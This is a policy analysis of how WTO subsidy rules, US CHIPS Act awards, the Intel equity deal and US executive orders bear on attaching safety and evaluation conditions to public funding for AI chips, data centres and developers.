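A financial contribution can be a grant, a loan, a share purchase, a loan guarantee, tax that the government chooses not to collect, or goods and services it provides other than general infrastructure. Companies could use the clean-energy credits to reduce their own tax, claim them as a payment from the tax office, or sell them to another taxpayer. According to *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou 2026), the panel found a financial contribution in all three cases. The sale was the least obvious case because a private buyer provides the cash, but the panel reasoned that the value still came from the government.

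The list of financial contributions includes government purchases of goods but does not mention services. A government that buys computing time, as the EU plans to do from its gigafactories, might therefore not be making a financial contribution. A panel in the Boeing dispute interpreted the list this way, but the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, later declared that this interpretation had no legal effect.

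The Agreement measures the benefit against market terms. For a loan, the benefit is the difference between what the company pays and what it would pay on a comparable commercial loan. For land or electricity, it is how far the price falls below an adequate price under local market conditions. In DS623 the panel compared companies that received the credits with taxpayers that did not, and found the recipients better off.

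A subsidy is specific if the law reserves it for certain companies, industries or regions. It can also be specific in practice, for instance if a few companies use most of it, receive disproportionately large amounts, or depend on an official's discretion to get it.

### Prohibited and actionable subsidies

The Agreement prohibits outright any subsidy that depends on exports or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. Such subsidies automatically count as specific, and the complaining country does not have to show any harm, so China won without proving that it had lost steel sales.

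Other specific subsidies are actionable, which means a country can challenge them only if they harm its interests, for example by injuring its own producers, displacing its exports or pushing prices down. Instead of going to the WTO, an importing country can run its own investigation and impose a countervailing duty, an import tax that offsets the subsidy.

| | Prohibited subsidy | Actionable subsidy | Countervailing duty |
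|---|---|---|---|
| What the complaining side must show | The subsidy depends on exports or domestic goods | A specific subsidy harms its interests | A specific subsidy injures its producers of the same goods |
| Who decides | A WTO panel | A WTO panel | Officials of the importing country |
| Time allowed | 90 days for the panel | 120 days for the panel | Normally one year, at most 18 months |
| Result | Withdrawal without delay | Withdrawal, or removal of the harm, within six months | A duty no higher than the subsidy |

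Suppose a government gives a manufacturer $500 million for a factory that will make a million AI servers worth $10,000 each. The subsidy comes to $500 a server, so an importing country could charge a duty of up to 5 percent if the subsidized servers harmed its own server makers. If the subsidy were worth less than 1 percent of the price, officials would have to drop the case.

The Agreement prohibits the export subsidy in Brander and Spencer's 1984 model. The research subsidies in their 1983 model, which are closer to how governments fund AI, are only actionable. The Agreement also does not cap a country's total subsidies, so it leaves ample room for a subsidy race.

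### Why the American defence failed

The panel found that the bonus breached the SCM Agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and an agreement on investment measures that affect trade. The United States did not deny that the bonus broke the rules, and relied entirely on a GATT exception for measures necessary to protect public morals. It argued that Americans found China's trade practices, including forced labour, theft of trade secrets and unfair competition, morally objectionable.

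The panel accepted that forced labour and theft were matters of public morals. It did not accept the broader claim about unfair competition, partly because the United States itself used subsidies and executive orders to pursue dominance in energy, semiconductors and AI. It also found that the bonus had no moral purpose. American officials had presented the bonus as a way to support industry, companies that bought Chinese steel still received the basic credit, and the steel rule excluded even steel from American allies.

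A government that favoured domestic technology and called the preference a safety measure would need evidence, dating from when it adopted the rule, that safety was the reason. It would also have to explain why a foreign product with the same safeguards did not qualify. GATT's exception for protecting human life and health would suit AI safety better than its public morals exception, but trade lawyers disagree about whether GATT exceptions can excuse a breach of the SCM Agreement at all.

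Galbraith and Wu expect governments to turn to the national security exception, under which panels have given them more freedom. In its filing *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025), the Office of the US Trade Representative had already invoked national security to defend part of the electric-car credit. China withdrew its claim against that part, so the panel never ruled on it.

### Testing a safety condition

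A safety condition that applies equally to domestic and foreign products breaks no rule, so it needs no exception. The table shows how the prohibition on local-content subsidies would probably apply to different conditions on AI funding.

| Condition | Is it a prohibited local-content rule? |
|---|---|
| An independent organisation evaluates each new model | No |
| The developer protects its models against theft | No |
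| The developer keeps its safety team in the country | Probably not |
| A domestic company carries out the evaluation | Probably not, but it may break rules on services |
| The developer trains its models on domestic chips | Yes |
| The developer uses chips with a security feature that only domestic firms make | Possibly |

The WTO prohibition on subsidies conditioned on the use of domestic goods applies even when that is only one of several conditions, so adding real safety requirements to a domestic-chip rule would not make it legal. DS623 confirmed that an optional bonus can also violate the prohibition.

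The prohibition covers only goods, so it does not apply directly to evaluations, which are services. A rule that reserves evaluations for domestic companies could still break the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) if the country has promised equal treatment to foreign testing companies. It could also become a local-content rule in practice, for example if the domestic evaluators approved only data centres that used domestic equipment. A funder could avoid both problems by accepting any evaluator that meets a published standard.

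The security-feature case is harder because the condition mentions no country. In a Canadian car dispute in 2000, the Appellate Body held that the prohibition also covers subsidies that depend on domestic goods in practice, even if the law does not say so. A government would face less legal risk if foreign chipmakers could realistically add the feature.

The rule about the safety team rests on a 2017 decision about the Boeing 777X. Washington State had offered Boeing a lower tax rate if it kept wing assembly in the state. The Appellate Body held that a requirement to produce something locally does not by itself require a company to choose domestic goods over imported ones.

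WTO law therefore permits most safety conditions but does not require governments to impose any. A subsidy is actionable if it harms another country commercially, but not merely because it endangers the public. If a government funded a risky model without requiring any tests, other countries could not complain to the WTO on safety grounds. They also could not treat weak regulation as a subsidy, because letting developers skip tests is not a financial contribution, even if it saves them money.

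### Whether compliance costs reduce the benefit

If a chipmaker gets a $100 million grant on the condition that it spends $30 million on security features it would not otherwise add, it is only $70 million better off. Officials calculating a countervailing duty would still probably count the full $100 million, because they compare the government's terms with market terms, and no private investor gives grants. US law lets the Commerce Department subtract only a few items from a subsidy, such as application fees and certain export taxes, but not compliance costs.

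In this example, a safety condition could make a subsidy a bad deal for an exporter. If the chipmaker sold all its output to a country that imposed the maximum duty and had to absorb the duty itself, it would lose the $100 million and still have spent the $30 million.

The answer could differ for land or electricity. The guidelines for judging their prices refer to market conditions, including "other conditions of purchase or sale". If the market rent for a site were $10 million a year, and the government charged $8 million but imposed safety requirements that cost the company $2 million a year, the company could argue that it received no benefit. No panel seems to have decided such a case.

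A government could avoid the problem by buying the safety work. If it paid a developer the market price for test results, the developer would get no benefit beyond what any customer would provide.

### Whether general tax relief is specific

A tax break is not specific if the law sets neutral, objective criteria and every company that meets them qualifies automatically. The American write-offs for equipment and research are open to every industry and appear to pass this test. A foreign government could argue that a handful of technology companies receive disproportionately large amounts, but this would be hard to prove because those companies also account for a large share of investment.

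Adding a safety condition could make tax relief more vulnerable to challenge. The Agreement requires neutral criteria, such as the number of employees, to be economic and to apply across industries. A tax credit for companies whose AI models pass a safety evaluation would be available only to AI developers, so it would probably be specific. Another country could then challenge it if it harmed trade in goods. This is a minor disadvantage, because a specific subsidy is not necessarily illegal, but WTO law still treats a general tax break without safety conditions more favourably than a targeted one with them.

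### Why most AI falls outside the Agreement

The SCM Agreement fully applies to subsidies for making goods such as chips, servers, and AI-equipped robots and cars. But companies mostly sell access to frontier models over the internet, by subscription or per use, which is generally trade in services.

Under Article XV of the GATS, members recognise that subsidies can distort trade in services and promise to negotiate rules, but they have not agreed on any. A country that thinks a services subsidy harms it may ask for consultations, and the other country must give the request "sympathetic consideration". It cannot impose countervailing duties on a service such as a chatbot subscription, because the service does not pass through customs.

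If South Korea subsidised a developer that took customers from a Canadian rival, and both companies sold servers, Canada could impose a duty or take South Korea to the WTO. If they sold chatbots instead, Canada could only ask for talks, unless South Korea had promised equal treatment to foreign companies in that sector without reserving the right to favour its own. Even then, Canada could complain only that South Korea had excluded Canadian suppliers from the subsidy.

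Data centres are harder to classify because they buy goods and sell services. An American subsidy for data centres could increase sales for foreign chipmakers, who would have no reason to complain. If the subsidy required American chips, they would have a strong case.

According to eTrade for all, a development partnership, the WTO's 2025 report on AI suggested that members update their services commitments and that more countries join an agreement that removes tariffs on technology products. These changes would make AI cheaper to trade but would not create general limits on subsidies for AI services.

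### The shelter that lapsed in 1999

For its first five years, the SCM Agreement protected some useful subsidies from challenge. Article 8 covered aid for research, for disadvantaged regions, and for adapting existing facilities to new environmental laws. If a government notified its programme in advance and stayed within the limits, other members could not respond with countervailing duties or ordinary complaints of harm. The protection was provisional, and members let it lapse at the end of 1999.

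The research rules allowed a government to pay up to 75 percent of the cost of industrial research, meaning a search for new knowledge that might lead to better products. The limit was 50 percent for development before a product was ready for the market. The environmental rules allowed a one-off payment of up to 20 percent of the cost of adapting a facility.

Alignment research would fit the research category fairly well. Under the old limits, a $40 million project could have received $30 million, or $20 million if it tested an early prototype that could not be sold. Tests of a finished model before release would probably not have qualified, because the shelter excluded routine changes to existing products. The environmental category offers a model for security work. If a new law required data centres to protect AI models against theft, a similar rule could shelter $2 million of a $10 million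 upgrade.

African members of the WTO have asked for Article 8 to return, with higher limits for environmental spending. Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026), written for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls this the most precise reform proposal such countries have made. Naidu also wants to protect the local-content rules that poorer countries use to build up industry, which the old Article 8 did not protect. Neither proposal mentions AI safety.

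Reviving WTO protection for certain subsidies could give governments a reason to attach safety conditions to their funding. If members protected subsidies only when the recipient passed an independent evaluation, a chipmaker with conditional support would be safe from duties that an unconditional grant might attract. Developers that sell only services would gain little, because they already face little risk of a challenge.

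WTO members are discussing subsidies as part of a wider reform. After a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, they set up separate talks on a "level playing field", development, decision-making and foundational issues. The EU has proposed treating subsidies that governments report to the WTO more favourably than unreported ones. This would suit safety conditions, because other countries can more easily check a condition they can read. But Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that a two-day meeting of the WTO's main governing council had agreed on no reforms.

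### Appeals that nobody can hear

The panel in DS623 told the United States to withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026. In February the United States appealed to the Appellate Body. According to The Daily Star's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*, that body has been unable to work since late 2019 because Washington blocks new appointments. A panel report does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so the October deadline had no legal force and China cannot get WTO permission to retaliate.

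More than 30 panel rulings are stuck in this way. Naidu points out that developing countries filed over half of the appeals, so the tactic is no longer only American. On 24 November 2026 the United States rejected a proposal by 132 members to fill the vacancies, the 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some members, including China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

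The ruling covered only the domestic-content bonus, so Naidu overstates it by describing the American programme as a prohibited subsidy regime worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In the solar farm example, three-quarters of the credit was never in dispute. Naidu's underlying complaint is still fair, since a rich country can lose a case and continue as before.

Even if the appeal system worked, a government that lost would have to withdraw the subsidy in future but normally would not have to recover money it had already paid. The case against the clean-energy bonus took 22 months from complaint to ruling. A government could pay out a large grant for AI servers in that time, and a ruling against it would then have little effect. One panel ordered repayment of a A$30 million Australian grant to a maker of car-seat leather, but other countries criticised the decision and later panels have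 not followed it. In the EU, by contrast, a recipient of state aid may have to return the money with interest.

Countervailing duties are a more practical threat because a country can impose them without waiting for a WTO ruling. They can reduce the profit on subsidised chips or servers, but they cannot make the manufacturer meet a safety condition. The Agreement also does not let an importing country charge a higher duty because a product is unsafe.

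### Airbus and Boeing

The longest subsidy dispute in WTO history took fifteen years to result in authorized tariffs, longer than large language models have been sold commercially, even though the WTO still had a working Appellate Body. In 2004 the United States complained about European support for Airbus, and the EU complained about American support for Boeing. The WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019, and a year later allowed the EU to put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods, as Blenkinsop reported for Reuters.

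The tariffs were 15 percent on aircraft and 25 percent on other products, including cheese, wine and tobacco. American importers paid about $2.2 billion in duties and European importers about $1.1 billion, according to EUbusiness. Much of the cost therefore fell on companies that had nothing to do with aircraft. Retaliation works by making other exporters press their government to settle, so it influences the subsidised company only indirectly.

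In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years and agreed on principles for acceptable support, including financing on market terms. The United States kept the right to reimpose its tariffs if European support crossed a "red line", according to its trade representative in the White House's *On the Record Press Call by United States Trade Representative* (2021).

The truce became less secure in 2026. EU governments agreed to extend their side of it before it expired in July, though ch-aviation's *EU extends tariff waiver on US aircraft parts* reported that they were still negotiating the length of the extension. In June the EU's investment bank had announced a €3 billion loan for research and development at Airbus. On 26 October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that his office had received no details of the loan and said the loan put the truce at risk,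 according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). The EU rejected the claim and said it remained committed to the 2021 deal. Three days later, Rogelberg's *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (2026) described a collapse as a possibility, so the truce seems to have survived at least until then.

The size of any subsidy in the loan depends on its interest rate. If Airbus pays one percentage point less than a commercial lender would charge, the benefit is about €30 million a year. Outsiders cannot calculate the subsidy without knowing the loan's terms. Similarly, a rival government could not know whether a safety condition in a confidential funding contract was strict or whether anyone enforced it.

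The 2021 deal is still a useful model because it set out what support each side would tolerate from the other. The United States, the EU and perhaps China could make a similar deal for AI chips and data centres, accepting one another's subsidies only if recipients had independent safety evaluations. The deal could also cover services and require each government to publish its funding terms.

The obligation would come from the new deal, not existing WTO law, and would be hard to enforce. The Airbus truce had force partly because both sides had won the right to retaliate, in cases the Appellate Body decided before it stopped working. No country has such a right over AI subsidies. A country would have to threaten tariffs that the other side had accepted in the deal, or impose them on its own authority, as the United States has done with extra duties on Brazilian goods. Brazil asked the WTO for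 a panel on those duties in November 2026, and if it wins, the United States can appeal that ruling as well.

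## US CHIPS Act awards and government equity stakes

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to help companies build and modernise chip plants in the United States, and the department attached many conditions to the money. By July 2026 it had awarded about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). Many of the plants will make the advanced chips that AI needs, but the published conditions concern construction, security and jobs, and none covers how anyone trains or tests an AI model.

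### What recipients had to promise

The Commerce Department reimburses part of a project's cost after the company has spent its own money and proved that it reached a milestone, such as finishing a building or reaching a minimum output. The first 40 projects had 161 milestones, the last of them in October 2033, according to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). The awards covered a median of 14.2 percent of projects' expected capital costs.

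A milestone normally has a target date, which the company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses the payment. The project also has a clawback date. If the company has not finished the project by then, Commerce may demand the return of money it has already paid.

The Act also limits what recipients do abroad. For ten years they may not substantially expand chip manufacturing in China and a few other countries, with exceptions for older kinds of chip. They may not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign entities, or license it to them. These rules apply to a company's entire business, and a company that breaks them can lose the whole award. Samsung and SK hynix accepted them even though both have large plants in China, which shows that companies will sometimes accept conditions that reach well beyond the subsidised project.

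The Commerce Department negotiated a share of unexpected profits for 27 of the 40 projects, mostly the larger ones. The median agreement started at $7.7 billion of profit and gave the government 22 percent of anything above that. A plant on those terms that earned $10 billion would owe about $500 million. The department meant profit sharing to encourage honest forecasts, because a company that understated its expected profit to win a larger grant might have to give some of the grant back. But officials set the thresholds well above the forecasts, so a company could understate its expected profit a little at no risk.

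The Act requires commitments to workers and local communities. Commerce went further and asked companies seeking more than $150 million to submit a plan for providing childcare to plant and construction workers. It also gave 13 companies a total of $296 million for training. Before making an award, officials examined the applicant's foreign ties, suppliers and cybersecurity.

### Intel's award from announcement to payment

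Intel, which designs and makes its own chips, received the largest grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) gives the dates of the two award announcements. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors about the August 2025 changes, reports the final payment.

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | Non-binding preliminary terms | up to $8.5 billion |
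| 26 November 2024 | Final award for six projects | up to $7.865 billion |
| By August 2025 | Payments under the original terms | about $2.2 billion |
| 27 August 2025 | Payment of everything left, in exchange for shares | $5.695 billion |

Intel's final award set aside $3.94 billion for plants in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio, $500 million for New Mexico and $65 million for training. Intel had a separate award of about $3 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

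In February 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030, citing business needs and market demand. In July it told local media that it might cancel the plant if it could not find more customers. Under the original agreement, Intel could not have collected the money for Ohio milestones it did not reach. The government gave up this condition in August, while the condition was protecting taxpayers as intended.

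### How auditors checked the conditions

Commerce Department staff check each milestone before paying. By April 2026, 11 companies had completed 24 milestones, all by the due date and about half by the target date. Another nine milestones were incomplete and past their target dates but not yet due. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the 24 payments with the agreements and found that 18 matched. Five were lower, by $15.4 million on average, and one was $9 million higher. Some of the differences arose because costs differed from forecasts. These results are good evidence that the milestone conditions worked, though GAO left Intel out of the count because its new terms were unusual.

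Other conditions get much less scrutiny. The Act tells Commerce's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to assess whether companies have kept their commitments to workers and communities. Commerce OIG's *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, a status report from June 2025, lists this duty and describes the awards, but does not evaluate any company's compliance. Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) names CHIPS oversight as a continuing challenge, but the audits issued in the previous six months covered the census, cybersecurity, weather satellites, broadband and financial management. The public can therefore see whether companies built their plants on time, but not whether workers got the promised training or childcare.

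GAO's *Selected Programs Did Not Fully Include Identified Practices to Enhance Oversight* (2025) also tested the CHIPS fund against nine practices for preventing fraud and waste, and found that it fully met eight. The fund had no documented procedure for evaluating audits, including recovery audits, which look for wrong payments that the government can reclaim. Commerce was the only agency in the review that did not agree with GAO's recommendations.

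### Repayments and withheld money

No company appears to have repaid a CHIPS manufacturing grant because it broke a condition. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or reduced. Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by April, about 42 percent of what it had awarded by then. Most of the rest was tied to milestones that were not yet due.

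Award money that the Commerce Department had not yet paid out probably still gave it some leverage. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators that grants worth 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Later that month Micron promised to invest more, which brought its grant below that share, and it received an extra $275 million. TSMC's grant had already fallen below 4 percent in March, when the company raised its planned investment.

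Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for chip research under the Act, including the award for a new national research centre. GAO describes the cancellations as part of a change of approach to fit the new administration's priorities.

Cancellations like these weaken conditions on other awards. Suppose a company has $100 million at stake, the required safety work costs $30 million, and the chance of detection is 35 percent. Cheating would cost the company $35 million on average, so it complies. If there is also a 25 percent chance that a new government will cancel the award whatever the company does, cheating adds only about $26 million to its expected loss, which is less than the cost of the safety work.

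### Do many conditions delay projects?

Opponents of long lists of conditions argue that every requirement gives officials more to review and companies more to negotiate, which delays plants and deters some companies from applying. The program was slow. Commerce announced its first preliminary terms 16 months after the Act passed and its first final award nine months after that. Samsung and TSMC postponed plants while they waited, and TSMC named uncertainty about the funding as one reason. One applicant told the press in 2024 that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected".

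The evidence that companies stayed away is weaker. Of 692 companies or projects that sent Commerce a statement of interest in manufacturing grants, only 92 followed with a full application by the deadline, according to the department's Office of Inspector General. But applicants had to submit a statement, and it was not binding. Demand for the existing money also exceeded what Commerce could meet, which was partly why it dropped a planned competition for research plants in March 2024.

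Supporters of the conditions can reply that projects were late for other reasons. TSMC blamed its first delay in Arizona on a shortage of workers to install equipment. Micron had to plan for the loss of more than 200 acres of wetland in New York. Demand probably mattered most. Intel postponed its Ohio project for lack of it, while TSMC reportedly moved its second Arizona plant up from 2028 to 2027 because of orders for AI chips. The Congressional Research Service says that fewer criteria could speed up reviews but might increase risk and reduce accountability.

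Since January 2025, Commerce has renegotiated the workforce terms of nine awards, with changes that included dropping childcare requirements. This offers a rough test of whether such terms slow construction. No one has traced any faster construction to the changes. One company delayed two projects by two years, saying it had decided to build a different plant first.

Waiting for the money delayed some plants, but there is little evidence that childcare or training rules caused the wait. Most of the review happened before the award, when each extra question could hold up the whole project. A safety condition that officials check during construction or before later payments would add much less delay.

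### How Intel's grant became a government stake

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.87 billion that it had mostly expected to receive as grants. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) divides the money into the $5.695 billion left from the CHIPS award and $3.175 billion for the Secure Enclave program. The average price was about $20.47 a share, below the market price. Intel gave no shares for the $2.2 billion it had already received.

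Intel had reasons to accept the share deal, which brought in $5.695 billion within a week. The remaining grant depended on milestones, including some for a plant Intel might never finish, and on an administration whose president had asked Congress to scrap the Act.

The government also received a five-year warrant to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip-making foundry business. The warrant acts as a condition on Intel's conduct by discouraging it from selling its plants, but it does not require Intel to finish any particular plant.

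Five days after the deal, Commerce rewrote the original agreement.

| Original condition | After 27 August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before payment | Removed |
| Share unexpectedly high profits | Removed |
| Follow workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| Limit expansion in certain foreign countries | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
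| Spend no grant money on dividends, share buybacks or plants abroad | Kept |

Commerce may still reclaim money if Intel breaks the remaining rules. Most of these come from the Act, whereas officials had written many of the dropped rules into the contract. A safety condition would probably last longer in a statute than in a funding agreement that the next administration can renegotiate.

Even when a requirement is in statute, the agency administering it can weaken it. The CHIPS Act requires target dates for completing projects. The Commerce Department met this requirement for Intel by redefining each project as complete once the company had spent the full amount of its award, $7.865 billion, on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce declared all six projects complete while construction continued in Ohio. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones.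 Officials could weaken a safety condition in the same way if they had the power to declare it met.

The government's stake in Intel was worth about $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, according to GAO, five times what the government had agreed to pay. That figure includes shares that Intel will release only as the Secure Enclave money arrives. A profit-sharing agreement was unlikely to bring in a comparable amount. But under the deal, the public lost most of its say over what Intel built with the money.

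Commerce has since asked other companies for shares. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave it $277 million of equity for a grant of the same size. In May 2026 Commerce agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies about $2 billion for quantum computing in exchange for shares (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

### From chips to AI developers

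On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Days earlier Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had proposed that the government take 50 percent of such companies.

White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund that would let Americans share in the profits of AI companies, perhaps through a dividend to every household. OpenAI had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper.

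In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A person familiar with the matter then told Reuters that the White House and Anthropic had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). No company had publicly agreed to hand over shares at the time. The administration's main agreement with AI companies since then has been the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

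Intel gave the government shares in return for money, so the government could have insisted on conditions before paying. If OpenAI donated a stake, the government would have no payment to withhold or grant to reclaim, so it would have to negotiate any safety duty as part of the gift.

### Would ownership help safety or speed?

A state that owns shares in a company can influence it only by voting or through special rights it negotiates. The US government's stake in Intel gives it very little influence. The government must vote with Intel's board on directors and most other proposals, except in a few cases, such as when a proposal would break the share agreement or harm Intel's relationship with the government. It has no board seat, according to Notebookcheck.

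A 5 percent stake in an AI developer on similar terms would not let the government delay a release or order more testing. Even if it could vote its shares freely, the government would be a small minority shareholder, and boards do not normally ask shareholders whether a model is ready. A 50 percent stake of the kind Sanders wants could let the government decide who runs the company. Special rights can also give the government power over specific decisions without a large holding. In 2025 it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto plant closures and moves abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of any model that had not passed an independent evaluation.

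Officials would still have to be willing to use such a veto. Critics of state ownership can fairly point out that a government that profits from a company has a reason to avoid rules that reduce its value. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, a 5 percent stake would have been worth $75 billion, and a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the government $7.5 billion on paper.

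The federal government already has an interest in company profits because it taxes them at 21 percent. A 5 percent equity stake would also entitle it to part of after-tax profits, raising its total share from 21 to about 25 percent. A 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60 percent. The smaller stake therefore adds little to the government's financial interest in fast growth, although paying dividends to households could make that interest more visible to voters and harder for politicians to ignore.

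The state's incentives also depend on which companies it owns stakes in. In the $1 trillion race based on Gan's model, a one-month delay costs one of the three labs about $16 billion. A state that owned 5 percent of that lab alone would lose $0.8 billion, so it would have a reason to help the lab keep up. If it owned 5 percent of all three labs, its gains on the other two would cancel the loss. In this respect, Altman's idea of equal stakes in every leading company is better for safety than a stake in one national champion. However, the state would still have an interest in beating foreign developers, and the companies' managers would still race one another.

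In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of concerns about their safeguards, then lifted them, according to PYMNTS. This is the best recent example of the American government restraining a frontier developer, and the government did so without owning shares in the company. Nobody can know whether it would have acted the same way as a shareholder.

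Chen, who criticises the administration's deals with technology companies, argues that the state should use this kind of power for the public instead of giving it up. For AI safety, that would mean keeping conditions on funding when the state takes shares. The Secure Enclave part of the Intel deal shows that this is possible, because the government pays that money only on the programme's terms and receives the matching shares as it pays. Under a similar agreement with an AI developer, the government could make each payment only after an independent evaluation of the developer's latest model.

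The Intel agreement also contains a term that a safety-minded government should leave out. If Intel never receives some of the Secure Enclave money, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the shares that money would have bought, for free. If $1 billion went unpaid, the government would get 25 million shares, worth about $2.6 billion at the July 2026 price. A funder that profits from withholding money has a reason to find fault with a recipient that has kept its promises, and a developer that expected this would have less reason to spend money on compliance.

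## Two US orders: AI data centres on federal land, and broadband money for states

The CHIPS Act contracts do not cover how companies train and test AI models. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, offered developers federal land for data centres on terms that included government evaluation of their models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials, in Executive Order 14365, to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

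An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use the money, land and powers that Congress has already given them, but it cannot create new funding.

### What the land order asked of developers

The January order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each, if possible. Companies would compete to lease the sites, and the winners would build data centres able to train frontier models and have them fully running by the end of 2027. Each applicant had to describe the training it planned to do at the site and how it would secure the work.

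Companies would have paid fair market value for the land, and for environmental reviews, new power lines and eventual demolition, so the lease would have contained no subsidy. The attraction was speed, as agencies were to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025 and the Energy Department was to look for underused grid connections.

| Subject | What the order required | Who would check |
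|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The Commerce Department's standards institute and AI Safety Institute would choose the standards |
| Computing hardware | Meet extra safeguards, with penalties | Defense, with Energy applying the same rules on its own sites |
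| Model evaluation | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations | The AI Safety Institute |
| National security | Take part in regular assessments and offer the government access to models | Federal agencies |
| Clean power | Buy enough new clean electricity to match the data centre's use hour by hour | No checker named |
| Labour | Plan for prevailing wages, apprentices and agreements with unions | Defense and Energy, when comparing bids |

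Labour standards counted only in choosing the winning bidders, alongside at least fifteen other criteria, so a bidder with a weak labour plan could still have won. The other conditions in the table were lease terms, except for the hardware safeguards, which the Department of Defense was to issue as regulations within a year.

The evaluation term was meant to assess "national-security or other significant risks" from models that anyone developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. The EU's gigafactory tender has no such requirement. But only the owner or operator of the data centre had to sign, so the order, like the EU tender, left a gap for developers that only rent chips.

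The order also set no standard that a model had to meet. A company had to cooperate with evaluations, but the order did not provide for delaying a release or ending a lease after a bad result. It attached penalties only to the rules on hardware. As landlords, Defense and Energy could have added a right to end the lease, but the evaluators worked for Commerce and would have had to persuade another department to use it. The secretaries of Defense and Energy could also leave out any term they thought did not serve national security or the public interest.

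Another lease term required developers to use an appropriate share of American-made advanced chips, or to have a plan for qualifying such chips for use in their data centres. WTO law would probably prohibit a subsidy with that condition, but the condition would have been easier to defend in a lease at market rent.

Each of these terms used up some of the government's limited bargaining power. Suppose a federal site let a company open its data centre six months earlier than a private site would, and each month was worth $100 million to the company. The company would accept conditions that cost it up to $600 million. If the clean-power rule cost $400 million, officials could ask for no more than $200 million of security and evaluation work.

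### What replaced it

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, 190 days after Biden signed it. Officials were due to choose the winning bidders by 30 June. No company appears to have signed a lease under the order, so it offers no evidence of how developers would have responded to the evaluation term.

The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still aims to build quickly and adds an offer of financial support. A project can qualify if it costs at least $500 million or adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The passage on financial support mentions protecting national security but does not require model evaluations or set labour standards.

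The Energy Department announced its four sites the following day. None of the lease terms in Biden's order automatically applies to these sites. The department can still put security or evaluation duties into a lease under its ordinary powers, so a tenant's obligations depend on the bidding documents and the lease for each site. Tenants could therefore have quite different duties, and later tenants could negotiate easier terms than earlier ones.

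The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center can still evaluate models by agreement with developers, but a presidential order no longer requires federal agencies to make such agreements a condition of leasing their land.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), is aimed at state governments. President Trump argued that fifty different sets of rules would hold back American companies in a race with foreign rivals. The order has three main tools:

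- The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of onerous state laws within 90 days.
- Agencies use federal money to discourage those laws.

The largest sum involved is in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it through the states. To the extent federal law allows, the order bars any state with a law on the Commerce list from receiving "non-deployment funds", the money left over after the state has paid for building networks.

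Other agencies must consider similar conditions for grants they award at their own discretion. A state could qualify by having no conflicting AI law, or by signing a binding agreement not to enforce its law during the grant period. A five-year grant could therefore stop enforcement of a safety law for five years without a repeal.

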